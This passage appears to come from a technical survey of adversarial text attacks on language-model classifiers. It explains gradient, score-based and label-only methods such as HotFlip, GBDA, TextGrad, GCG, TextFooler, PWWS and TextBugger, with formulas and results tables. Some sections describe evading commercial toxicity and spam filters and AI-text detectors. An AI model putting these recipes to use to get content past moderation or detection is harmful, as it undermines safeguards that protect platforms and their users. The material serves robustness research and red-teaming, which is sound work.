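The word with the best gradient estimate can be a worse choice than another candidate, and only a forward pass on each reveals this, so a sensible attack uses the gradient to make a shortlist and then tests the words on it. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Perturbations Propagate* with six small language models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. At each randomly chosen position, they took the 50 tokens with the highest estimates, ran the model on each, and kept the best one if it raised the loss. As a control, they put random tokens in the positions that the attack had changed. The attack did more damage than the control on all six models, and because the positions were identical, this shows that the choice of token mattered. The experiment measured damage to next-word prediction, not to a classifier's labels.

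### Several changes

One replacement is often not enough, and the effects of several don't add up. In the film review, "terrific" lowered the confidence by 0.23 and "sluggish" by 0.12, but together they lowered it by 0.48. The attacker therefore needs a new gradient after each change. HotFlip uses a beam search, which at each step calculates a gradient for every altered text it has kept, extends those texts with the highest-scoring changes, and keeps the best b results. It scores a sequence of changes by adding their estimated effects, each calculated from the text just before that change.

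A beam search of width b that makes r changes takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Making four character changes to the film review with a beam of ten takes about 40 of each. Testing every possible character at every step would take about 130,000 forward passes. The search can also insert and delete characters. It treats an insertion as a series of replacements in which each later character in the word moves one place to the right. It scales down the scores of these longer operations so that they aren't chosen merely because they change more positions.

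Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads characters and sorts news stories from the AG News dataset into four topics. They allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters and rejected any change that produced another known word. The beam search made the model choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. When they required only 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Changing "mood" to "mooP" was enough to switch the model's label for a story about Soweto from World to Sci/Tech. People sorted the altered stories with a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for the originals.

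The same method did far worse when it replaced words to attack a small convolutional network that classified sentences from film reviews. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the cosine similarity between their embeddings had to be above 0.8. The attack could not replace very common words or swap one form of a word for another. It found 41 adversarial examples with one or two changes, 2% of the sentences that the network had classified correctly.

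Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the weakness of character-level models partly to how they handle unknown words. A word-level model gives every unknown word the same embedding, whereas a character-level model builds a new one for each misspelling. A small edit can therefore change the embedding a lot, and the new embedding may be close to that of an unrelated word. For example, the nearest neighbour of "loral", a misspelling of "local", was "moral".

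### GBDA: optimising a distribution over words

HotFlip produces a definite text after every change. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, an attack that produces definite texts only at the end. GBDA gives every position in the text a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Because probabilities can change by small amounts, the attacker can adjust them with ordinary gradient descent and then draw actual texts from them.

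For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the attacker adjusts a table Θ of n × V numbers. A softmax converts each row into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. At the start, every entry in a row is 0 except the one for the original token, which is 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a value of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84%, and the other tokens share the rest equally.

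The model needs an embedding at each position, and GBDA supplies a weighted average of all the token embeddings. This brings back the original difficulty, because the average of "superb" and "terrific" is not a word either. The attacker could find an average that fools the model although neither word does. Guo and colleagues deal with this by using the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to each entry and divides by a "temperature" T before applying the softmax:

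π̃ⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵥ + gᵥ)/T).

Here gⱼ is a random number from a Gumbel distribution. With this noise added to the entries, the chance that token j has the highest total exactly equals the token's probability. Suppose the entries for "superb", "terrific" and "great" are 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the noise is 0.1, 1.6 and −0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.6 and −0.3. At T = 1 the weights are 0.37, 0.60 and 0.03, a blend of the three words. At T = 0.1 "terrific" has a weight of 0.993, so the model receives an input very close to a real word. A low temperature keeps the search close to real text, while a higher one gives smoother gradients.

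The attack then minimises the average, over random draws, of

L(Θ) = margin loss + λ_lm × NLL + λ_sim × (1 − BERTScore).

The margin loss is zero once a wrong label outscores the correct one by a set amount. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how unlikely the altered text is under a language model, which penalises clumsy wording. BERTScore measures similarity by pairing each word of the original with the most similar word in the altered text, using embeddings that take context into account, and gives rarer words more weight. The two λs set how much fluency and similarity count relative to success. These penalties replace the yes-or-no constraints of other attacks, so a bad substitution can still get through if it lowers the margin loss enough.

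Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per task. For each text, they ran 100 rounds of optimisation and then sampled up to 100 altered versions, stopping at the first one the model got wrong.

| Task | Target model | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic | BERT | 95.1% | 2.5% |
| Yelp, sentiment | BERT | 97.3% | 4.7% |
| IMDB, sentiment | BERT | 93.0% | 3.0% |
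| AG News, topic | GPT-2 | 94.8% | 6.6% |
| IMDB, sentiment | XLM | 87.6% | 0.1% |

GBDA took about 20 seconds to generate each adversarial example. It can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, and its table has 300,000 entries for a text of just ten tokens. It also outputs tokens, while a deployed classifier takes text and splits it into tokens itself, sometimes differently. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which the model then splits into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail, and they measured accuracy after splitting the text again.

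Some of GBDA's successes are doubtful. In one example, a model judges how a second sentence relates to a first. The first states that pesticide levels should not exceed the official criteria "where available". The second originally stated that there was "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration in water, and the model correctly called this a contradiction. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the model switched to entailment, meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. The similarity penalty allowed this change even though it altered the sentence's meaning, and after it, contradiction is hard to defend as the correct answer.

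### TextGrad: choosing the positions and the words

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) returned to a short list of candidates for each position but still optimised probabilities. Before the search starts, a language model proposes likely tokens for each position, and filters remove antonyms listed in WordNet, word fragments and very common words. The attack then optimises the probability of changing each position and the probability of choosing each candidate there. The position probabilities can sum to at most k, the number of changes allowed.

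Each step has three parts:

1. The attack draws 20 actual texts from the current probabilities, calculates a gradient for each, and averages them.
2. It moves the probabilities a short way in the direction that lowers the model's preference for the correct label and keeps the text fluent.
3. It restores the limits. If three positions have reached 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and k is 2, it subtracts 0.1 from each, so that they add up to 2 again.

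This is projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, applied to probabilities instead of pixels. After 20 steps, the attack draws 20 final texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the model. If none does, it restarts from different probabilities, up to ten times, though it needed fewer than two restarts on average.

Hou and colleagues compared the attacks on BERT classifiers for five tasks. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, and MNLI, RTE and QNLI test inference. Every attack could change at most a quarter of the words, except GBDA, which has no fixed limit. HotFlip and the greedy search, which ranks candidates by their effect on the model's prediction, used TextGrad's method of proposing words. The table gives attack success rates.

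| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 54.4% | 45.5% | 48.1% | 49.3% |
| GBDA | 85.7% | 93.4% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 70.3% |
| Greedy search | 87.8% | 88.2% | 60.7% | 68.0% | 60.4% |
| TextGrad, no sampling or restarts | 78.3% | 85.4% | 59.0% | 55.1% | 54.2% |
| TextGrad, no restarts | 90.3% | 91.9% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 94.1% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 74.5% |

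HotFlip did worse than the greedy search on every task, and by more than 30 points on SST-2 and MNLI. Measuring a replacement's effect worked much better than estimating it from the gradient. TextGrad without sampling also did worse than the greedy search on every task. Its gradients became useful only when it calculated them at actual texts instead of at blends of words. Part of the full TextGrad's lead came from restarts. With sampling but no restarts, it beat the greedy search on four tasks and did worse on QNLI. On AG News, a black-box attack not in the table did slightly better than the full TextGrad, at 74.7%.

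On SST-2, TextGrad took 3.65 seconds per text and GBDA took 11.44. TextFooler, which uses only the model's confidence scores, took 1.03 seconds and succeeded on 82.8% of the texts. TextGrad's advantage was greatest when few changes were allowed. When attacks could change at most 5% of the words, it succeeded on 31.6% of the sentences, compared with 20.1% for the next-best attack and 9.3% for HotFlip.

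GBDA's results also depend on its penalties. Guo and colleagues' result for BERT on AG News corresponds to a success rate of 97%, but Hou and colleagues measured 70% on the same task. They had set the similarity weight to 200, the top of the range Guo and colleagues considered, because lower values gave poor texts. The two experiments used different BERT classifiers, so the weight may not explain the whole gap.

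Even TextGrad's fluent texts often changed the correct label. Four people labelled 100 of its successful attacks on SST-2, and on average only 43.5% of the texts kept their original label. If that share held for all its successes, its success rate of 93.5% would fall to about 41%.

### Gradient search against more recent classifiers

Many recent white-box attacks use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which combines HotFlip's estimate with direct testing. At each step it ranks replacement tokens by gradient, draws a batch at random from the top of the ranking, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) applied GCG to classifiers built from the Pythia language models, including one for film reviews and one for spam. On these two tasks, extra computation generally helped the attacker less against larger models.

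Other attacks combine gradients with a language model. A2T-MLM uses the gradient to decide which words to attack and a language model to choose the replacements, so it doesn't have to estimate the effect of moving to a distant embedding. *WADBERT* (2026) tested it on a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests. The detector held up fairly well against black-box attacks, with accuracies between 63% and 84%, but less well against A2T-MLM. The attacks changed computer code as well as language, and the paper warns that an altered request with a high similarity score may no longer be valid or harmful. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) attacks toxic comment classifiers in a similar way, using gradients at the embeddings to guide a language model's choice of substitutes.

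*GradEscape* (2025) attacks classifiers that detect AI-generated text. Before the attack, less than 2% of the AI-written texts escaped detection. GradEscape evaded two advanced detectors, MPU and CheckGPT, more often than all the rival methods did. It changed only a few words on an easy dataset but reorganised the text on a harder one. Extensive rewriting is less of a problem here than in sentiment analysis, because a text written by one AI system and reworded by another is still AI-generated. The attacker only has to preserve the text's intended meaning.

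### Where gradient search fails

The error in HotFlip's estimate grows quickly with distance. Doubling the length of a jump doubles the estimate but quadruples the leading term it omits, which comes from the curvature of the loss. The formula also favours long jumps, since among words in the same direction the furthest always scores highest. The top-ranked words therefore include many of those for which the estimate is least reliable.

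Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how unreliable the gradient estimate is. They used GCG to find short texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. This goal differs from changing a label, but the search and the estimate are the same. Among the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens, those near the top were hardly more likely to improve the text than those near the bottom, although the few very large improvements came disproportionately from the top. When a language model proposed the tokens instead, many that helped had poor gradient rankings. Punctuation and formatting tokens were especially undervalued. An attacker who tests only a handful of top-ranked tokens will miss many good ones.

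Theory based on small movements has the same problem, because a direction in embedding space may not correspond to any actual change of words. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, pair a classifier with a second model that measures whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning. A text is easy to attack if some small change moves it far in the classifier's embedding space but hardly at all in the second model's. The largest possible ratio of the first squared distance to the second is λ*. If changes are limited to a distance of η in the second model's space, they can move the text by up to η√λ* in the classifier's. With λ* = 9 and η = 0.1, that is 0.3, and if the boundary between the labels is further away, no change of this kind can reach it. But the result describes a smooth approximation near the original text. Real paraphrases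 match it only if they are numerous and closely spaced enough that one lies near the most damaging direction.

Even with perfect estimates, a search that improves the text one step at a time can get stuck. If two replacements raise the loss only in combination, an attack that accepts only changes that help immediately will never find the pair. Grammar can cause the same problem. Changing "the acting is superb" to "the actors are superb" takes two replacements, and either one alone makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a strict grammar check rejects both. Results also depend on luck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the gap between the best and worst runs was typically 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from text written by a language model gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. Their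 own method, which starts from several independently built texts and mixes gradient-guided changes with a language model's suggestions, beat GCG on 70% of 486 features.

Constraints cause a more basic difficulty, because the gradient tends to point to words that the attacker is not allowed to use. A good classifier has learned that negative words signal a negative review, so adding them is the quickest way to lower its confidence that a review is positive. "Dreadful" will raise the loss more than "terrific", but it also changes the correct label. The same tendency led Papernot and colleagues' attack to insert "Excellent" into a negative review.

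Requiring a replacement to be similar to the original word can weaken the attack, as the two-dimensional example shows. HotFlip's word-level attack required a cosine similarity above 0.8, which excludes candidates b and c, whose similarities to the original word are 0 and 0.71. A word at (0.9, 0.3) passes with a similarity of 0.95, but its estimated effect is 0.31, less than a quarter of b's. Replacing strict rules with penalties doesn't remove this tradeoff. When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, heavier penalties led to weaker activations across the whole set of features they tested.

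Gradients can also fail to guide an attack when a defence masks them or when text passes through a spellchecker, which has no gradient, before reaching the classifier. The attacker can then use attacks that need only the model's confidence scores.

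## Black-box attacks that see confidence scores

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can edit the text, submit it and read the model's confidence. Testing edits directly can work better than estimating their effects, as it did when the greedy search outperformed HotFlip, but each query tests only one altered text. Most score-based attacks therefore start by finding which words are worth changing.

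### Ranking words by importance

The usual method deletes each word in turn and measures how far the confidence in the correct label falls. Write F_y(X) for the model's confidence in the correct label y on text X, and X∖wᵢ for the text without its i-th word. The importance of that word is

I(wᵢ) = F_y(X) − F_y(X∖wᵢ).

If deleting wᵢ changes the predicted label to ȳ, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence in ȳ, F_ȳ(X∖wᵢ) − F_ȳ(X), to the word's score. With only two labels, this rise equals the fall in confidence in the original label, so the score doubles.

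The model initially classifies the film review "It is slow in places, but the acting is superb" as "positive" with a confidence of 0.91. The table shows invented confidences for deleting five of the review's ten words, one at a time. Deleting any one of the other five barely changes the confidence.

| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.38 | 1.06 (the label changes) |
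| but | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| acting | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| places | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.04 |

"Slow" comes last because deleting it makes the classifier more confident that the review is positive. Yet replacing "slow" with "sluggish" lowers the confidence to 0.79. Deletion measures how much the classifier relies on a word, which is only a rough guide to how far a substitute can lower its confidence.

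### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler around this ranking. The attack works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn, sorts the words by importance, and drops very common ones such as "the" and "when".
2. For the most important remaining word, it collects up to 50 candidates from an embedding space adjusted to bring synonyms together. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word.
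3. It removes candidates that are a different part of speech. It then puts each of the others into the text and rejects it if a separate sentence-embedding model scores the new text as too dissimilar.
4. It submits the surviving versions to the target model. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original text and stops.
5. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence most, if any does, and repeats steps 2 to 4 with the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

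On the film review, TextFooler first replaces "superb" with "terrific", which lowers the confidence to 0.68. Suppose that no substitute for "acting" or "places" helps. The attack then replaces "slow" with "sluggish", which lowers the confidence to 0.43 and changes the label. With five candidates for each of the four words, this takes 31 queries: one for the original, 10 for the deletions and 20 for the candidates.

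Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on several classifiers, including BERT, which was then among the strongest.

| Task | Average length in words | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, film-review sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News, topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp, sentiment | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
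| IMDB, sentiment | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI, inference | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Older networks did even worse. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to zero after TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words. The fake news detector was the most robust, because the attack could easily make it label a real article fake, but making it label a fake article real was much harder.

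To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues attacked words in random order while changing the same share of them. BERT then kept 68.3% accuracy on MR instead of 11.5%, and 59.2% on SNLI instead of 4.0%. Removing the sentence-similarity filter from the original attack lowered accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2% and reduced the number of queries, but the altered texts were less similar to the originals.

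### PWWS: counting what a substitute gains

A word can matter a great deal to the classifier and still have no useful synonym. Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes this into account when it orders the words. It first finds the best substitute for each word, the one that lowers the confidence most, and records the drop as ΔPᵢ. It then measures the word's saliency Sᵢ, the drop when an "unknown word" marker takes its place. The score that sets the order is

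H(wᵢ) = φ(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ,

where φ is a softmax, which turns the saliencies into weights. Saliencies lie between −1 and 1, so the largest weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. The gain from substitution therefore often decides the order.

Suppose that masking words in the film review has the same effect as deleting them. The weight of "superb" is then e^(0.53 + 0.04), or about 1.8, times that of "slow". Their best substitutes gain 0.23 and 0.12, respectively. If the other words have no useful substitutes, "slow" moves from last place to second, and PWWS changes the label with its second replacement. However, PWWS has to test every substitute for every word before it changes any of them, which takes many queries for a long text.

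Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with two attacks that used the same source of synonyms but replaced words in a simpler order. On IMDB, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 86.55% to 10.00% when the attack went through the words in reading order, to 9.64% when it ordered them by saliency alone, and to 5.50% under PWWS. PWWS also replaced only 3.81% of the words, compared with about 15% for the other two.

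Choosing words by saliency alone was thus hardly better than going from left to right, which seems to contradict the TextFooler experiment. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, whereas an attack that can keep replacing words until the label changes can succeed even with a poor order.

PWWS may also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another, choosing a name that is common in texts with other labels. This can change the facts in the text. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still applies PWWS to test samples because people are less likely to notice the changes.

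### Candidates from a language model

TextFooler and PWWS look up synonyms without regard to the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list may suggest "broke" for "poor". BAE and BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keep the importance ranking but get candidates from a masked language model, which predicts words from their context. Roth and colleagues point out the drawback that the attacker cannot store these candidates and reuse them for another text, because they depend on the context.

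A substitute can fit the context and still change the meaning. If BAE masks the last word of "the food was good", the language model may propose "bad". BAE therefore requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 and, for replacements, the same part of speech. BERT-Attack masks words only to rank them. It leaves the original word visible when looking for substitutes, which makes unrelated suggestions less likely and lets one pass of the language model produce candidates for every position. For sentiment tasks, it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

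Li, Ma and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. The target was BERT.

| Task (original accuracy) | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (95.6%) | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| | Genetic | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| AG News (94.2%) | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
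| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | Genetic | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |

BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler, but it needed far fewer changes and queries. Its constraints also differ, so its better candidate substitutions may not fully explain why it needed fewer.

The BAE experiments separate the effect of the candidate source from the effect of the edit type. When BAE only replaced words, it lowered BERT's accuracy less than TextFooler did on six of seven datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that a target trained from BERT may be less vulnerable to BERT's suggestions because the two models started with the same parameters. When BAE could also insert a word next to each replacement, it was stronger than TextFooler on all seven datasets. On MR, BERT's accuracy was 30.7% under TextFooler, 44.1% under replacement alone and 19.2% under replacement with insertion.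 Much of BAE's improvement therefore came from a larger set of permitted edits.

### Words that matter only together

Importance ranking scores one word at a time, so it can give low scores to words that have the same effect. Suppose a classifier gives "The acting is superb and the script is brilliant" a confidence of 0.97. Deleting "superb" lowers it to 0.95 and deleting "brilliant" lowers it to 0.94, because either adjective is enough to make the review positive. The words score only 0.02 and 0.03, although deleting both lowers the confidence by 0.57, to 0.40. Scoring every pair would reveal this, but a text of 215 words has 23,005 pairs.

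A further problem is that greedy replacement never revisits a choice. "Terrific" may be the best substitute for "superb" when no other word has changed, but another synonym may do more damage once "sluggish" has replaced "slow". *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how each fixed choice reduces the combinations the search can still reach.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm to search combinations of word replacements. The algorithm starts with 60 altered versions of the text, each with one replacement. It picks pairs of parents, favouring versions that get a high confidence score for the wrong label, and builds each child by choosing each word at random from one of the two parents. Each child gets one more replacement, and the best version passes unchanged into the next generation. The search stops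 when a version changes the label or after 20 generations.

If one parent version of the film review contains "terrific" and the other "sluggish", a child has a one in four chance of inheriting both words. The search can therefore combine useful edits without first identifying which positions matter.

On IMDB reviews, the genetic search changed a recurrent network's label for 97% of texts, compared with 52% for a greedy baseline. But the baseline chose words at random, so this does not show that genetic search works better than ranking words by importance. In Li, Ma and colleagues' tests, the genetic search did worse than TextFooler on Yelp and AG News, although the constraints differed.

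Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, compared searches more fairly by giving them the same substitutes, and introduced a particle swarm search. Each particle is an altered text, and the search records the most damaging version each one has reached. At each step, the search may copy words into a particle from that version and from the best version found by any particle. Early on, it copies mostly from each particle's own best version, which spreads the search out. Later, it copies mostly from the shared best, which draws the particles together. It also replaces words at random throughout, but this becomes less likely as more words change.

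The table gives the success rates of attacks on BERT that use synonyms from WordNet. The greedy search is the one from PWWS, and no attack could change more than 25% of the words.

| Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| Particle swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |

On IMDB, the greedy search missed adversarial examples for at least 23% of the texts. The genetic search did not always beat the greedy search. Against a recurrent network on SNLI, it succeeded on 51.4% of texts, compared with 57.7% for the greedy search. The swarm search beat both in every comparison, and it also succeeded more often when it had more substitutes to choose from. With HowNet, which offered about 11 substitutes per word on SST-2 instead of three, it succeeded on 91.2% of the SST-2 sentences, but people assigned the original label to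 only 72% of a sample of these successes.

Population searches need many queries to achieve these successes. In the Yelp experiment by Yoo and colleagues, the swarm used about 120 times as many as a greedy search. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, try to reduce the number with Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the scores from earlier queries and uses its predictions to choose the next text to submit. The statistical model also estimates how much each position affects the score and updates these estimates as results arrive, so the attack doesn't depend on a ranking fixed at the start. For long texts, the attack works on blocks of words and uses only part of the query history. Once it has an adversarial example, it looks for one with fewer changes. Lee and colleagues report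 higher success rates than earlier attacks, with significantly fewer queries and changed words.

### TextBugger and commercial services

Those experiments used models that the researchers ran themselves. In *TextBugger* (2018), Li, Ji and colleagues tested commercial services. Their attack saves queries by ranking sentences first. It submits each sentence separately, discards those whose label differs from the whole text's, and starts with the one the service classifies most confidently. It then deletes that sentence's words one at a time to rank them. For a 215-word review with ten sentences of equal length, this takes about 32 queries before the first edit, compared with 215 for ranking every word in the review.

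TextBugger tries five edits on each word and keeps the most damaging one. It can insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with a look-alike or one from a nearby key, or replace the whole word with one that has a similar embedding. A misspelling often turns a familiar word into one outside the classifier's vocabulary. The altered text must keep a similarity score with the original above 0.8.

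The sentiment tests used IMDB reviews and the toxicity tests used Wikipedia comments. The last column gives the success rate after the researchers ran the altered texts through Microsoft's spellchecker.

| Service | Task | Original accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed | Success after spellcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | sentiment | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | sentiment | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
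| Microsoft Azure | sentiment | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | sentiment | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Google Perspective | toxicity | 98.7% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| ParallelDots | toxicity | 72.4% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 40.3% |

Attacking Amazon's service took an average of 4.61 seconds per review. The researchers reported their results to the companies, which said they would fix the problems in the next version, so the figures describe the services as they were in 2018.

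The spellchecker helped considerably, but it corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word substitutions, and an attacker expecting a spellchecker could use more of them.

These attacks don't always change only a small share of the words. *ReinforceBug* (2021) reports tests in which TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average, and calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate. On a Twitter dataset, TextBugger also altered 97.67% of the web addresses. A spam message whose link no longer works is useless to the spammer, even if it passes the filter.

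### What an attack costs in queries

For a text of n words, TextFooler uses one query for the original, n for the ranking, and one for each candidate that survives the filters. Guo, Zhong and colleagues report the average number of queries it used on each of four datasets. The last column is calculated from the average text lengths.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Average queries | Share spent on ranking |
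|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 110 | 18% |
| AG News | 43 | 255 | 17% |
| Yelp | 152 | 406 | 37% |
| IMDB | 215 | 733 | 29% |

These attacks use most of their queries to test substitutes, so a better word ranking saves more queries than it uses if it leads the attack to the right words sooner. The number of queries also depends on the target model. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler needed 524 queries per IMDB review against a convolutional network but 1,134 against BERT.

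An average also doesn't show how much a query limit lowers the attack's success rate. Guo, Zhong and colleagues tested TextFooler against BERT with fixed query limits. On MR, it succeeded on 13.7% of texts with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. On IMDB, its success rate rose from 40.3% with 400 queries to 75.0% with 1,000. TextBugger did better than TextFooler at the lowest limit on every dataset, reaching 32.6% on MR, but TextFooler did better on MR with 150 queries.

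### When scores are rounded or withheld

A provider can make these attacks harder by returning less precise scores. Rounding to one decimal place wouldn't protect the film review, because "terrific" would still lower the score from 0.9 to 0.7 and "sluggish" would lower it to 0.8. Rounding helps more when the classifier is very confident or the text is long, because a single word may then barely change the score.

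An edit that lowers the confidence from 0.9999 to 0.9990 raises the probability of a wrong label tenfold. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the confidence falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which brings it closer to zero, where a two-class label changes. If scores are rounded to two decimals, both are 1.00 and the attacker learns nothing. Importance ranking then produces mostly ties. The attacker can still change several words at once until the rounded score moves, but this takes more queries and doesn't show which word was responsible. Deliberately miscalibrated scores could similarly mislead the search without removing any adversarial examples.

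If the provider returns only the label, the attacker cannot rank the words whose deletion leaves the label unchanged. Guo, Zhong and colleagues write that most real-world interfaces withhold confidence scores, but their experiments show that this does not necessarily stop an attacker with few queries. With 50 queries per text on MR, label-only attacks changed BERT's answer for 90.7% of texts, far more than TextFooler or TextBugger. They also changed more of the words, 14% to 31% on average, compared with 11% in TextFooler's successful attacks. Importance ranking is therefore a poor use of a small number of queries when larger changes to the text are acceptable.

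## Black-box attacks that see only the predicted label

Label-only attacks have no word ranking to follow, so most work in the opposite order from TextFooler. They first find any altered text that fools the model, however clumsy, and then edit it until it resembles the original.

### How much a label reveals

A two-class model that returns only a label can give two answers, so each query yields at most one bit of information. It yields a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If an edit changes the label with probability q, the answer carries on average

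H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. Suppose that replacing one word changes the label one time in fifty. The answer then carries only 0.14 bits, because the attacker could nearly always have guessed it. A confidence score rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits, and it often moves when the label doesn't. Having more classes helps only a little. Ten labels allow up to 3.3 bits per query, but most small edits still return the original label.

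The film review "It is slow in places, but the acting is superb" has 1,175 versions with one or two words changed. Suppose that exactly one of them changes the label and the attacker has no information about which one. Each query tests a single version, and the answer "positive" rules out only that version, so the search takes 588 queries on average. If each answer could rule out half of the remaining versions, 11 queries would be enough.

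The attacker learns more from a query when the label is harder to predict. Replacing many words at once often changes the label, and if the text is only just past the point where the label changes, restoring a single word can change it back. Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack on spam filters used the same idea, working from a message that the filter only just blocked.

### Starting from a text that already fools the model

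Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, introduced the route that most later attacks follow:

1. The attack replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms, one after another, until the label changes or it has replaced 30% of the words. As in TextFooler, each word has up to 50 candidate synonyms, which must be the same part of speech as the original.
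2. It puts original words back for as long as the label stays wrong, starting with those that make the text most similar to the original.
3. It looks for closer synonyms for the words that are still changed. It accepts a new synonym only if the label stays wrong and the similarity doesn't fall.

On the film review, the attack might replace "places" with "spots", then "slow" with "sluggish", then "superb" with "terrific". The label changes only after the third replacement. The attack then tries restoring each original word. Restoring "slow" or "superb" returns the label to positive, but restoring "places" does not, so "places" goes back in. This takes seven queries, counting the original, and produces the two-word adversarial example from the earlier table.

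In the last two stages, the attack uses the label only to check whether a candidate is acceptable. It guides the search with the similarity score, which the attacker calculates without querying the target. The third stage uses a genetic algorithm much like that of Alzantot and colleagues, except that it chooses parents by their similarity to the original text instead of by the model's confidence.

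Most of the reduction in changed words comes from restoring the original words. Against BERT on IMDB, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring originals reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic search then reduced it to 3.1%. On Yelp, the figures were 24.3%, 9.7% and 6.7%.

The genetic search needs many queries, however. Improving one position can take 51 queries, one to test the original word and up to 50 to test its synonyms. The attack may revisit each position 25 times, so a text with ten changed words could need 12,750 queries for these tests alone.

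### Saving queries

In 2022, Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, replaced the population of candidates with a single one and moved it through embedding space. For each word i, the attack stores a vector pᵢ, the difference between the embeddings of the substitute and the original word. It adds a small random vector βuᵢ to each pᵢ and turns the result back into words. To do this, it starts from the original text and makes the largest changes first, stopping as soon as the label is wrong. It then compares the new text v′ with the current one x′ and estimates a gradient:

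gᵢ = −[sim(x, v′) − sim(x, x′)] / β × uᵢ.

If the random move raises the similarity from 0.80 to 0.83 and β is 0.1, then gᵢ is −0.3uᵢ. The attack moves against the gradient, so it continues in the direction uᵢ. If the similarity had fallen, it would have moved in the opposite direction. Two penalties also keep the vectors short and push small ones to zero, which restores the original words. This gradient describes the similarity between texts, which the attacker can calculate, whereas white-box attacks use the gradient of the model's loss.

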